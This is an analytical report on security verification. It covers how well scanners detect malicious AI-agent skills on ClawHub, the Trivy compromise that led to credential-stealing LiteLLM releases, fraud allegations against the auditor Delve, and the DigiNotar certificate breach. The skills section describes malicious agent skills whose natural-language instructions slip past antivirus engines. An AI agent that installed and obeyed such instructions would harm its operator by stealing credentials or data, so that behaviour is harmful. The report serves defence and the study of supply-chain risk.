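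That estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary attacks. The researchers spread their generated skills across many kinds of attack, whereas real attackers mostly repeat what works. Of the 703 malicious skills they collected from public sources, 81% came from two accounts. On those alone, VirusTotal rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. It seems good at recognising known malware and poor at recognising new attacks.

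VirusTotal raised only four false alarms on 4,000 harmless skills in the same test. But those skills came from ClawHub's most downloaded, which had already passed its screening, so a low number of false alarms was likely.

Scanners that catch more malicious skills tend to raise many more false alarms. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. At those rates, in a marketplace with three malicious skills per 1,000, it would catch nearly all the malicious skills but raise about 550 false alarms for every 1,000 skills scanned. Adding a language model raised the false alarms in the test to 40 of the 60 harmless skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combined 13 public collections, also found that detectors catching most malicious skills flagged many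 unfamiliar harmless ones, while scanners with fewer false alarms missed many more malicious skills.

These rates can also change quickly. Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills that had a VirusTotal result in March 2026. By the end of May, the share was under 8%. The skills had changed, but a drop that large suggests the scanner, or the way ClawHub recorded its results, had changed too.

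### Do the scanners have different jobs?

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things, so the disagreement is not a defect. VirusTotal looks mainly for malware in files. SkillSpector looks for skills that ask for too much power or do not properly disclose what they do, and its findings are advice rather than accusations. One scanner can therefore reasonably flag a password-stealing program while another flags a badly documented television remote.

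The verdicts fit this explanation. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones, or 6.8%. VirusTotal flagged 12.7% of the suspicious skills and 72.8% of the malicious ones. Fifty of the malicious skills were not flagged by any scanner, and for those the judge relied on other information, such as where the skill came from.

Scanners also sometimes appear to disagree only because they label the same problem differently. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that two scanners had flagged the same command in one skill, one as a supply-chain attack and the other as data theft. But different labels can't explain the ClawHub figures, which count whether a scanner flagged a skill for any reason.

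The explanation has two weaknesses. First, the judge read the scanners' results, so the division between them could partly reflect how it used those results. If it treated a VirusTotal flag as a sign of malware and a SkillSpector flag as a reason for caution, the two scanners would seem to specialise even if both were often wrong. Second, SkillSpector's own categories also include data theft and dangerous code, yet it reported no issues in 192 of the 206 malicious skills. According to the paper, this is probably because the evidence was mostly in bundled code or in the skill's origin, which SkillSpector does not fully examine. That is plausible, but then an operator who saw "data theft" on SkillSpector's list of risks could easily overestimate what a clean result covered.

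If the scanners do have different jobs, their results are not second opinions on each other. Users would learn little about malware from a clean SkillSpector result, or about excessive permissions from a clean VirusTotal result.

### Does adding scanners help?

An operator with three scanners could reject a skill if any of them flags it, if at least two do, or only if all three do. The published counts show roughly how each rule would have performed:

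| Reject a skill if flagged by | Skills rejected | Malicious skills rejected | Malicious skills let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 150 | 56 |
| Any scanner | 35,600 | 156 | 50 |
| At least two | 6,447 | at most 34 | at least 172 |
| All three | 468 | at most 14 | at least 192 |

The limits in the last two rows follow from the totals. The scanners raised 190 flags on 156 malicious skills, so at most 34 of those skills can have had more than one flag. SkillSpector flagged only 14, so all three scanners can have agreed on at most 14.

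Rejecting every skill that any scanner flags would remove more than half the marketplace. It would reject 30,375 more skills than using VirusTotal alone, and only six of the additional skills are malicious. The skills that remain would also be more likely to be malicious, at 1.6 per 1,000 (50 of 31,853), compared with 0.9 per 1,000 among skills that VirusTotal did not flag.

This happens because SkillSpector flagged a much smaller share of the malicious skills than of the others, so rejecting the skills it flagged mostly removes non-malicious ones. Based on these labels, an operator who needed 1,000 skills would end up with more malicious ones after adding two scanners. The rule helps an operator who wants to avoid suspicious skills, because their share falls from 36% to 17%. This benefit may be overstated, though, since the judge used SkillSpector's findings to label skills as suspicious.

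The two stricter rules fail in the opposite direction, by letting malicious skills through. Requiring all three scanners to agree before blocking a skill would miss at least 93% of the malicious ones.

People often expect too much from extra scanners because they assume that the scanners make mistakes independently. Three scanners that each miss one malicious skill in ten would all miss only one in 1,000 if their mistakes were independent, but still one in ten if they always missed the same skills. On ClawHub's 206 malicious skills, independent mistakes would have left about 46 undetected, close to the actual 50. The main problem was that two of the scanners rarely flagged this kind of skill. Shared mistakes could still be common, because the 206 exclude any malicious skill that all three scanners and the judge missed.

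Several clean results can therefore look more reassuring than they are. Gao and colleagues warn that scanners that check for similar things may miss the same threats, so even many clean results cannot establish that a skill is safe. *Safety and Operations* gives an example of the VirusTotal results that ClawHub showed users: "62/62 vendors flagged this skill as clean." But antivirus engines mainly examine files, and only about a fifth of the records in the ClawHub data include any file besides the instructions. OpenClaw itself noted that malicious instructions in ordinary language will not match a virus signature. In November 2026, ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* reported the security firm AIR's finding that skills.sh still listed a malicious skill with three separate audits marked "PASS".

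Scanners can also be wrong when they agree that a skill is dangerous. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases in which both Cisco's scanner and a language model had raised serious concerns, and used a language model to compare each skill with the software project it came from. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. In most of the others, the project plausibly explained what the skill did. An attacker could defeat this check by building a convincing project around a malicious skill, but two reviewers who looked at 18 of the projects by hand judged all of them harmless.

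### Using several scanners without counting votes

ClawHub no longer gives VirusTotal the decisive role it had in February. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a guide for users, described VirusTotal's results as "telemetry" that did not replace ClawHub's own analysis. The current version doesn't list VirusTotal. It lists SkillSpector, ClawScan's own analysis, and a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. ClawScan considers whether a skill's powers fit its stated purpose. This can avoid many of the false alarms that a vote among scanners would produce, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on one language model.

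According to the guide, Tencent's scanner cannot inspect one type of compiled file, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains such a file until Tencent fixes this. Failing closed like this is a sensible way to handle a known blind spot. ClawHub also labels unfinished audits "Pending" and failed ones "Error", so users can tell a missing verdict from a clean one. But even "Pass" means only that ClawHub found no visible issue above low risk, and ClawHub hides low-confidence findings.

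An operator can likewise use each scanner for what it detects best. The importer could reject any skill in which an antivirus engine recognised known malware, and compare a permissions warning with what the skill is meant to do. A skill that reads invoices needs to open files, so a warning about file access is no reason to reject it, but a request for the owner's email password needs an explanation. Koc and colleagues suggest running skills in a sealed environment and watching what they do. They consider this the most accurate check, but it is too expensive to apply easily to a whole marketplace.

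None of these methods would protect an operator whose scanner had been hijacked, as happened in the LiteLLM case in March 2026. If scanners recorded their verdicts in public logs, as certificate authorities do with website certificates, outsiders could more easily spot bad ones. ClawHub's dataset, however, covers only one day.

Having a person review every suspicious skill would be a lot of work for a large operator. Based on ClawHub's verdicts, about 378 of every 1,000 skills would need review. An importer that needs a dozen skills would have to review about five. It could then let its agent install only the exact versions that the scanners or its reviewer had cleared, and give the agent access only to the invoice folder, so that a skill the scanners had wrongly cleared could do less damage.

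## LiteLLM in March 2026: a hijacked scanner and disputed audit certificates

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. Developers of AI agents often use it, sometimes unknowingly because other agent software installs it automatically. A copy usually holds an access key for each model its owner pays for, so anyone who can insert code into LiteLLM can steal those keys.

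BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, relied on two outside services for its own security. It ran Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security, as part of building its software. Delve, a start-up that promised to get companies through security audits in days, arranged the certificates BerriAI showed to customers. In March 2026, attackers hijacked Trivy and apparently used it to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Less than a week before those versions appeared, an anonymous writer had accused Delve of faking its clients' audits, which Delve denies.

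### How attackers took over Trivy

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first break-in to late February. Trivy's developers keep its code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software, where automated jobs build each new version. Attackers exploited a mistake in the setup of those jobs to steal a token, a password used by programs, that gave them wide access to the project.

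The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. Because the team did not cancel them all at once, the attackers may have been able to read new tokens as the team issued them. Trend Micro, a security company, quotes Aqua's admission that the replacement "wasn't atomic and attackers may have been privy to refreshed tokens".

On the evening of 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. Many organisations run Trivy through a GitHub add-on called trivy-action and choose a version by its label. The attackers also moved 76 of the add-on's 77 labels to point to malicious code. An organisation that had used the same label for years received that code at its next scan, with no sign that anything had changed.

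Aqua says it contained the attack in about three hours, but its own list of exposure times shows that people could still download malicious copies of trivy-action until 05:40 the next morning, 12 hours after the attack began. On 22 March the attackers came back, published two more malicious versions of Trivy and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

The malware contained the name of TeamPCP, a group known for stealing from cloud systems. Aqua notes that someone else could have planted the name but finds the attribution plausible.

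Aqua, which has an obvious reason to reassure paying customers, found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products. It builds them separately from the free edition and adds new code to them later, so that staff can review it first. The delay probably helped, since the malicious program was available for only about three hours.

### Why the scans looked normal

The altered add-on was a 204-line script. Roughly the first half stole passwords and keys, and the second half was Trivy's genuine scanning code. The script sent off the stolen data before scanning the user's software and producing the usual report. The malicious version of the main program stole data and scanned at the same time.

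The scan report was probably correct, too. Trivy's attackers wanted what the scanner could access, so they didn't need it to give false verdicts, whereas the certificate authority DigiNotar was useful to the attackers who broke into it because it could issue false certificates. An operator who rechecked every Trivy result that day for false clearances could therefore have found nothing wrong and missed the attack.

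Software companies usually run a scanner inside their build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes their software. The pipeline needs passwords for cloud services and keys for publishing new versions, and the scanner can often read them. Trend Micro calls a hijacked scanner "a credential harvesting platform with legitimate access to secrets". A program that opened every file on a machine would normally look suspicious, but a scanner is expected to do this. A popular scanner runs inside many organisations, so one break-in at its maker can expose all of them.

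The attackers seem to have understood this. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, someone used the same infrastructure on 23 March to attack KICS, a scanner from another company, Checkmarx.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, LiteLLM 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download software. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after. Both contained code that collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes and had deleted them by 16:00.

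Discovery might have taken longer if the attackers had been more careful. Trend Micro reports that a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, and developers noticed when their machines crashed.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), give three reasons why a hijacked scanner could do this much damage. Every step of their pipeline ran in one shared environment. The keys for publishing LiteLLM were stored in that environment and did not expire. The pipeline also fetched Trivy without specifying a version, so it accepted the newest one. Fixing any one of these would probably have stopped the attack.

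The link to Trivy is likely but unproven. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) qualifies it with "we believe". Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* cautioned that nobody had confirmed which machine or session the attackers took the key from, and that only BerriAI's own investigation could rule out other routes. The official Python security advisory, which Openwall (2026) republished, more firmly attributes the exposed key to Trivy.

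It is also unclear when the key was stolen. Snyk says LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy and lost the key on 24 March. That is hard to reconcile with Aqua's timeline, in which version 0.69.4 was available for only a few hours on 19 March. The attackers may have stolen the key that day and kept it. If so, BerriAI could have prevented the attack by replacing its keys in the five days before the attackers used the stolen one. Aqua's post of 22 March told anyone who might have run a malicious version to replace their keys.

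### Who escaped, and why

Pinning, which means telling software to install one exact version, such as 1.82.6, protected LiteLLM users from the malicious code because the attackers had added new versions and left the old ones alone. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made package were also protected, because it pins everything it installs. Users were at risk if they, or agent software acting for them, requested the newest version during those hours.

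The attackers changed the code that trivy-action's version numbers pointed to, so pinning a version number did not protect users. They needed to pin a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the code itself. Any change to the code produces a different hash, so the user's system would detect a swap.

Only the newest label, 0.35.0, still pointed to safe code. Aqua gives two explanations. One is that a GitHub feature for locking releases had protected it. The other is that the attackers had built their malicious versions from the code it already pointed to, so changing it risked drawing attention. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered labels too, possibly because the attackers had locked them after changing them. Aqua warns that the badge does not stop anyone from moving a label, so users should not treat it as a sign of safety.

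Users who pin a version also miss security fixes until somebody updates the pin. As a compromise, Dholakia and Jaff plan to have LiteLLM wait before adopting any new version of the software it depends on. Waiting one day would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM and version 0.69.4 of Trivy, but this only works if other people install new versions sooner and discover the problem. A delay might not have helped with trivy-action, because the attackers had copied the original dates onto their malicious code, so a system that trusted those dates would have treated the releases as several years old.

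### The known harm

The most prominent victim is Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that recruits people to help train AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported for Fortune that Mercor had confirmed a major data breach. Hausfeld, a law firm suing over the breach, says in *Mercor Data Breach* that several terabytes of data were reportedly stolen, potentially including sensitive personal information about contractors and job candidates.

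SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* adds that Meta paused its work with Mercor, and that Mercor was reportedly one of "thousands" of affected companies. That number may include companies that installed a malicious version but lost nothing important. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

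The contractors were several steps removed from the original mistake. They had trusted Mercor, which used LiteLLM, whose maker used Trivy. Probably few of them had heard of LiteLLM or Trivy.

### Limiting what a verifier can reach

A scanner can check software without having the key used to publish it. BerriAI has since begun to divide its pipeline into four isolated environments, with two for tests, one for security scans and one for publishing. With that separation, an attacker who hijacked the scanner could steal much less.

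BerriAI is also replacing its permanent publishing key with temporary ones. PyPI checks that a request comes from the project's own pipeline, then issues a key that soon expires. A temporary key stolen on 19 March would have expired by 24 March. But an attacker who controlled the pipeline could request a new one.

The same principle applies to the importer whose agent pays invoices. A scanner running on the agent's computer might be able to read the importer's bank login and its suppliers' records. The importer could instead run the scanner in a separate environment that contains only the skill, and restrict which web addresses the scanner can contact. The malware in Trivy first tried to send the data it collected to a misspelt version of Aqua's address, which a list of approved addresses would have blocked. But its backup method was to post the data to the victim's own GitHub account, and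 a software company's list would probably allow GitHub.

A remote verifier is safer in this respect. The service that checks Copilot Studio's tool calls can leak the conversations it receives, but it can't access files that nobody sent it. But it collects data from many customers in one place, which makes it an attractive target too.

A verifier's access can cause harm even without an attacker. LiteLLM (2026) describes an incident dated 18 March involving guardrails, which are checks that an operator can attach to an AI model's inputs and outputs. Some guardrails returned the whole request with their verdict, and LiteLLM copied all of it into its logs, including the keys users had sent. Anyone with access to the logs could read those keys. An operator can avoid this by removing keys from a request before passing it to a guardrail, and by logging only the verdict.

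### The allegations against Delve

Delve sold software that helped companies prepare for security audits. Large customers often refuse to buy software unless the seller can show a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm describes and assesses the seller's security practices. A Type 1 report covers how those practices are designed, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. Many customers also ask for a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Delve's software collected the evidence and helped write the documents, which an outside auditor was then supposed to check and sign.

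Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT, and investors valued it at $300 million. On 18 March 2026, a writer using the pseudonym DeepDelver published a long article about the company. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes the writer as a former client.

*The Delve Scandal*, Sherry's article in the business magazine Inc., sets out the accusations. DeepDelver claims that Delve invented evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and relied on auditors in India who approved reports without properly checking them. The article also claims that Delve's product barely used AI, and that clients became "compliant" by clicking through pre-filled forms.

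The main evidence came from a leak. In December 2025, Delve's clients received an anonymous email with a spreadsheet that allegedly contained hundreds of SOC 2 reports, all identical according to the email. Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, confirmed the leak a few days later but told clients it did not affect the validity of their reports. DeepDelver later compared the leaked reports and found that each used exactly the same words to describe how well a particular security procedure worked. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a less established source than Inc., puts the number of reports at 493 or 494 and describes the leaked documents as drafts.

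Delve replied on 20 March that its templates were "starting points only" and that overlap was normal, because most compliance software gives clients a standard set of security measures. It added that clients could choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network of independent, accredited firms. TechInformed reports that Delve also said in this reply that only these auditors issue final reports, and that it offered customers free new audits on 24 March. On 3 April the founders called the article "a coordinated smear campaign" by a malicious actor and accused its author of fabricating claims and taking data out of context.

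Templates can explain why two companies describe their security measures in the same words. They explain identical test results less well, because an auditor should write those only after testing the measures at each company. But an auditor may reasonably use a stock sentence whenever a measure passes. Proof that the conclusions were written before anyone had done the tests would be much stronger evidence than matching text. If the leaked documents were drafts, it also matters whether the auditors changed them before signing.

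DeepDelver's anonymity makes the claims harder to assess, and Sherry notes speculation that the writer has ties to a competitor. Some support has come from a named client, the software company Wispr Flow, which began its own review after the article appeared and found gaps "between policy and implementation". The admission is believable because it was awkward for a certified company to make. The gaps don't prove fraud, because a company's practices can slip after an honest audit. In Complex Systems' *Delve into compliance theatre*, the commentator Patrick McKenzie explained why he found the claims credible, but he added no new evidence.

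Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, removed the company from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways". At least one lawsuit over the Mercor breach names both BerriAI and Delve as defendants and refers to a whistleblower's account of misconduct at Delve. Others name only Mercor, such as the case ComplianceHub.Wiki identifies as Deboni v. Mercor.io Corporation. Neither the allegations in a lawsuit nor Y Combinator's decision proves misconduct by Delve, and The Tech's account, published in April, mentions no finding against the company by a court or regulator.

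### LiteLLM leaves Delve

LiteLLM's website advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 27001 certification, and BerriAI had twice hired Delve to help obtain such certificates, according to DigitalToday. On 30 March, less than a week after the malicious releases, BerriAI announced it would redo its certification with Vanta, a Delve rival. Its chief technology officer said the company would choose its own independent auditor.

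In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia presented the move as part of a commitment to security and did not name Delve, as TechInformed observed. The move therefore shows that BerriAI wanted certificates people would believe, but not whether it thought the old ones were false.

BerriAI's choice of its own auditor does not remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays for its own assessment.

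### What an operator could have noticed

Nothing in Trivy's scan reports would have alerted an operator, but Aqua had disclosed the first break-in on 1 March, 18 days before the malicious versions appeared. Cautious operators could have pinned the scanner to a fingerprint that day or moved their own keys out of its reach. Most people would probably have felt reassured, though, because Aqua had announced the problem and replaced its credentials.

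The altered code also contained signs of forgery. GitHub had digitally signed many of the original changes, but the attackers' versions were unsigned and carried dates from years such as 2021, even though they were built on code from March 2026. People are unlikely to check such details by hand before every scan, but an operator's system could detect the altered code automatically by recording the fingerprint behind each label and stopping if it changed.

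The malicious versions of LiteLLM were even simpler to spot, because they had no matching release on GitHub. A system that checked for a matching release before installing a package could have rejected them.

Operators had much less information for judging Delve. Someone buying software from one certified company normally sees only that company's report, and can't tell from it that hundreds of others use the same words. BerriAI offered its reports on request to customers on its enterprise plan, so many LiteLLM users had only the certification claim on its website.

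A customer who did obtain the report could have asked which firm signed it, who chose that firm, and what the firm tested. Delve's advertised speed was also a reason to ask questions, because software can collect documents in days, but a Type 2 report is supposed to show that security measures worked over a period of months. After the scandal, Delve offered customers engagement letters from auditors, which would show that an auditor had agreed to do the work but not that it had done it.

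The Trivy team identified the attack on its scanner within about three hours, and machine crashes revealed the malicious versions of LiteLLM. If the allegations against Delve are true, its clients relied on worthless reports for far longer. A worthless certificate causes no immediate crash or missing data, so a company's customers have little reason to investigate until something else goes wrong.

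### Would sound certificates have prevented the attack?

A good auditor might have made the attack less likely. LiteLLM's publishing keys were permanent and every step of the pipeline could read them, which a careful review of access rights should catch. If an auditor had objected and BerriAI had moved the keys, the hijacked scanner could not have taken them.

But SOC 2 largely lets companies choose their own security measures, and the auditor mostly checks whether the companies follow them. A company could pass without pinning its scanner to a fingerprint, just as an AI agent can earn the AIUC-1 certificate without anyone scanning its model files. An auditor would probably have counted the use of Trivy in BerriAI's favour, because regular scanning is a standard precaution. No audit of BerriAI would have revealed that attackers had access to Aqua's systems.

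The certificate gave customers some information about how BerriAI managed its security during an earlier period, but they could not use it to judge whether the version of LiteLLM published that morning was safe. The same attack could have happened even if the certificate was sound, so the attack is not evidence that Delve's work was fraudulent.

BerriAI's experience later in the year supports this distinction. After March it paused releases, rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments and hired a security firm, Veria Labs, to look for weaknesses. It also began digitally signing its ready-made packages so that users could confirm where they came from. Yet on 21 October 2026, by LiteLLM's own account, its pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, which again stole credentials.

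A user who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the package came from BerriAI. But the signature identified only the package's source, and an attacker inside the pipeline could obtain a genuine one. In November, BerriAI stopped signing with a stored key. This gives attackers one less thing to steal, but it would not stop them from misusing a pipeline they already controlled.

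BerriAI has also replaced its Delve-era audit. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, an undated announcement, says an independent auditor validated the new report. Users who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM avoided the October attack, regardless of whether they had read an audit report, because the attackers again did not alter the old versions.

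## DigiNotar: a compromised certificate authority

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority (CA) that began in 1998 as a joint venture of notaries. It sold website certificates, certificates for legally binding digital signatures, and certificates for the Dutch government's online services, such as the vehicle and property registers. In July 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue hundreds of false certificates. Somebody then used one for Google's websites to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar had known about the break-in for almost six weeks before outsiders exposed it, and it went bankrupt about three weeks after that.

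### How the intruder issued false certificates

The intruder broke into DigiNotar over the network, which bypassed the strong physical security around its CA servers. To reach them in person, staff had to pass a set of interlocking doors, have a hand scanned and enter a PIN. *Black Tulip*, the final report of the security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the first break-in to 17 June 2011, when the intruder took over two public web servers. From there the intruder reached the office network and, on 1 July, the part of the network that held the CA servers. The firewall should have kept outsiders away from that part, but the intruder disguised the connection as ordinary secure web traffic and could then operate the servers remotely.

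To issue a certificate, the intruder also needed an active private key. DigiNotar kept its private keys in a separate device, and an employee had to activate each one with a smartcard and a PIN. But several servers automatically signed updated lists of revoked certificates, which they could do only while a key was active. Staff had therefore apparently left keys active, and the intruder could use them too. Fox-IT could rule out misuse for only one CA, which served card payments in shops, because its smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault the whole time.

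The commonly cited figure of 531 false certificates comes from the servers' logs. The intruder issued 283 on 10 July, 124 on 18 July and another 124 on 20 July. They covered 53 names, including Google, Facebook, Skype, Microsoft's update service and the CIA.

The true number of false certificates could be lower or higher. DigiNotar said the last 124 were copies of the previous batch and that it had stopped them from getting out. But Fox-IT recognised false certificates by their unlikely names, so it could have missed one for an ordinary Dutch company. It also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Even if 198 of these belong to false certificates already counted, nearly 40 remain, although software errors could explain some of them. The logs aren't reliable enough to determine the number, because DigiNotar kept them on servers the intruder controlled and Fox-IT found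 signs of tampering.

### What DigiNotar knew and did not disclose

DigiNotar had an automated test that compared the certificates it had issued with its business records. The test had stopped working. When staff repaired it on 19 July, it immediately revealed the mismatch. (A minister's letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, gives 19 June, but Fox-IT's final report has July.)

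DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find that day, and found more on 20 and 27 July. It hired a security firm, ITsec, to investigate. On 28 July the company learned that someone in Iran had checked whether one of the false certificates was still valid. By the end of the month its staff believed they had contained the incident.

DigiNotar missed the most important false certificate, the one for Google. Revoking a certificate requires its serial number, but the logs recorded only names, and the intruder had deleted database records. Fox-IT later recovered the Google certificate's serial number from a deleted file. The logs still showed more false certificates than the database did, so DigiNotar would probably have realized that its list was incomplete if it had compared the two carefully.

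DigiNotar did not tell the government about any of this. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the Dutch government's audit service, notes that companies issuing government certificates had a contractual duty to report serious incidents. DigiNotar formally reported the break-in to the police on 5 September, a week after it became public.

### The attack on people in Iran

Large-scale use of the Google certificate began on 4 August. Fox-IT thinks the attacker probably fed false answers to the servers that look up website addresses, so people who typed in a Google address reached a fake site. The fake site's certificate had a genuine DigiNotar signature, so most browsers accepted it.

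Many browsers also checked whether the certificate was still valid through DigiNotar's own status service, which returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses. The standard for such services at the time allowed that response for any certificate not known to be revoked, even one the CA had no record of issuing. From 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reported every unknown certificate as revoked.

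About 95% of the queries came from Iran. The others came mainly from services that people use to hide their location, so many of those users were probably in Iran too. The number of addresses only roughly indicates the number of people, because several people can share an address and some older browsers never sent queries. The attacker could have collected passwords, read email and used it to reset passwords on other sites. Fox-IT could not tell how often this happened without data from Google. Its evidence pointed to an intruder in Iran, but the public report does not name a government. *Second firm warns of concern after Dutch hack* (Sterling, 2011), an Associated Press report, says the breach probably helped the Iranian government spy on dissidents.

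On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a Chrome security warning on a Google help forum. Chrome checked Google's certificates against a built-in list, a method called certificate pinning, and the one DigiNotar had issued did not match. Browsers without such a list accepted the certificate, and by 28 August the attack had been running for more than three weeks. Germany's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, Govcert, which called DigiNotar on 29 August. DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening.

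### What the audits had covered

DigiNotar had passed its audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers, most recently in March 2011, three months before the break-in. Dirkx describes a full examination every three years, partial checks each year, and no surprise visits. Some audits looked mainly at how managers controlled their processes, while others also tested the technical set-up. The government's supervisors relied heavily on the auditor's opinion but did not treat this difference as important.

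Fox-IT found that a single username and password gave access to all the CA servers, which belonged to one Windows domain (a group of computers with shared logins). The password was weak, and the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software. The telecoms regulator OPTA concluded that DigiNotar would have failed to meet the legal requirements even without the break-in.

The administrator of the bankrupt company objected that the audits had never criticised the single domain. OPTA's *Beslissing op bezwaar beëindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) answered that a measure does not meet the standard just because an auditor did not criticise it. This is sensible, but the supervisory system worked on the opposite assumption. Dutch law presumed that a company with a valid audit certificate complied with the rules, and OPTA itself based its supervision largely on audit reports. OPTA did not ask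 for the March audit report until 31 August.

OPTA supervised the certificates behind legal signatures but not website certificates, the kind the attacker used against people in Iran. The European standard that the auditor applied also concerned signature certificates.

Each organisation had relied on a check by another. The ministry responsible for government certificates believed that DigiNotar kept them on separate systems, and it trusted the auditor, whom an accreditation body had approved. Nobody had asked whether one password could give access to all the systems. A later review, which a minister summarised for the Tweede Kamer, recommended that auditors pay more attention to the computer systems themselves, as well as to how managers ran them. It also supported a legal duty to report incidents.

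### A government that could not switch at once

On 30 August DigiNotar told Govcert that the intruder had affected only certificates sold under its own brand. The government passed this reassurance to the public bodies that used DigiNotar's government certificates. According to a speaker in a Tweede Kamer debate, an official said on 31 August that DigiD, the login that citizens use for public services, was safe because the state's certificates followed a separate route. Two days later Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out false government certificates.

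That night the interior minister announced that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar. The state took over the company's operations with the agreement of its American owner, Vasco. The review by the Dutch Inspectorate of Security and Justice, *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, gives two reasons for the takeover. The government needed someone to keep revoking certificates, and to issue a few where necessary, while users moved to other suppliers. It also wanted to isolate the problem, because browser makers might otherwise have rejected every certificate under the Dutch state's own root, including those from other companies.

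The government had no list of which public bodies used DigiNotar's certificates, or for what, so officials had to compile one during the crisis. They let each organisation arrange its own replacements, partly because a central scheme would have required them to decide which organisations went first.

Most browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities around the time of the announcement. Microsoft planned to block DigiNotar's certificates through a Windows update, but delayed it in the Netherlands by a week at the request of officials, who feared it could interrupt payments and other essential traffic. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case*, a legal commentary, points out that the delay also allowed possibly compromised transactions between citizens and the government to continue.

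The risk was hard to measure. Fox-IT found no proof that the intruder had issued false government certificates, but it warned that DigiNotar's software might be able to produce a false certificate with the same serial number as a genuine one. Even the stricter status service would have approved such a certificate. Dirkx considers the delay a success, and it did protect public services from serious disruption, but the people using those services may still have been at risk.

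OPTA, less patient than the ministry, ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September, which required the company to revoke the certificates it had issued for legal signatures. Organisations of notaries and bailiffs sued for more time to replace theirs. A court in The Hague rejected their claim on 27 September, and DigiNotar revoked the certificates the next day.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* examined both the company and how the government protected its digital communication with citizens. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, the board found that the leaders of public bodies were much too distant from digital security, although they were directly responsible for it. This is consistent with the missing list. An organisation whose leaders never discuss which outside services it depends on is unlikely to have a replacement ready.

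### Who bore the losses

People in Iran lost the privacy of their email and possibly much more. They had no contract with DigiNotar, and most had probably never heard of it. DigiNotar's customers had to replace their certificates in a hurry, the Dutch state had to staff and manage the emergency response, and Vasco lost its subsidiary.

DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September, which left little prospect of compensation from the company. Neither Dirkx's review nor OPTA's decision mentions any money recovered from DigiNotar, Vasco or the auditor. Sterling reports that Dutch prosecutors began a preliminary investigation into whether the slow disclosure was criminally negligent. The bankruptcy administrator challenged OPTA in court, arguing that it should have given DigiNotar time to correct its faults and that the abrupt end had harmed the company and its customers. OPTA replied that the law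 allowed extra time only for faults that did not make the certificates themselves unreliable.

### Why Comodo stayed trusted

Comodo, one of the largest CAs, had its own break-in four months before DigiNotar issued its first false certificate. On 15 March 2011 an attacker took over the account of a partner company that checked applicants on Comodo's behalf. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) lists nine false certificates, including ones for Google, Yahoo, Skype and Mozilla's own site for browser add-ons. Browsers blocked the certificates but kept trusting Comodo. Its certificate business now operates as Sectigo.

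Comodo disclosed the incident much faster. An internal check caught the attack almost immediately, and Comodo revoked the nine certificates. By 25 March Mozilla had published two reports on the incident. According to eWEEK's *Comodo's SSL Certification Attack Only One Step in a Larger Attack*, Comodo knew that the attacker had received one of the certificates but was not sure about the other eight. The attacker tested one, but Comodo had already revoked it. Comodo saw no later attempts to use any of the nine. This is not conclusive, because Comodo was relying on queries to its status service, and an attacker can often block those queries.

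Prompt disclosure would have helped people in Iran more than it would have helped DigiNotar. If the company had disclosed the breach by 28 July, browser makers would have had a week to act before the mass interception began. But DigiNotar would probably still have lost their trust. The intruder had controlled all eight of its CA servers, and Fox-IT concluded that the industry's standards at the time required browser makers to remove DigiNotar's CAs.

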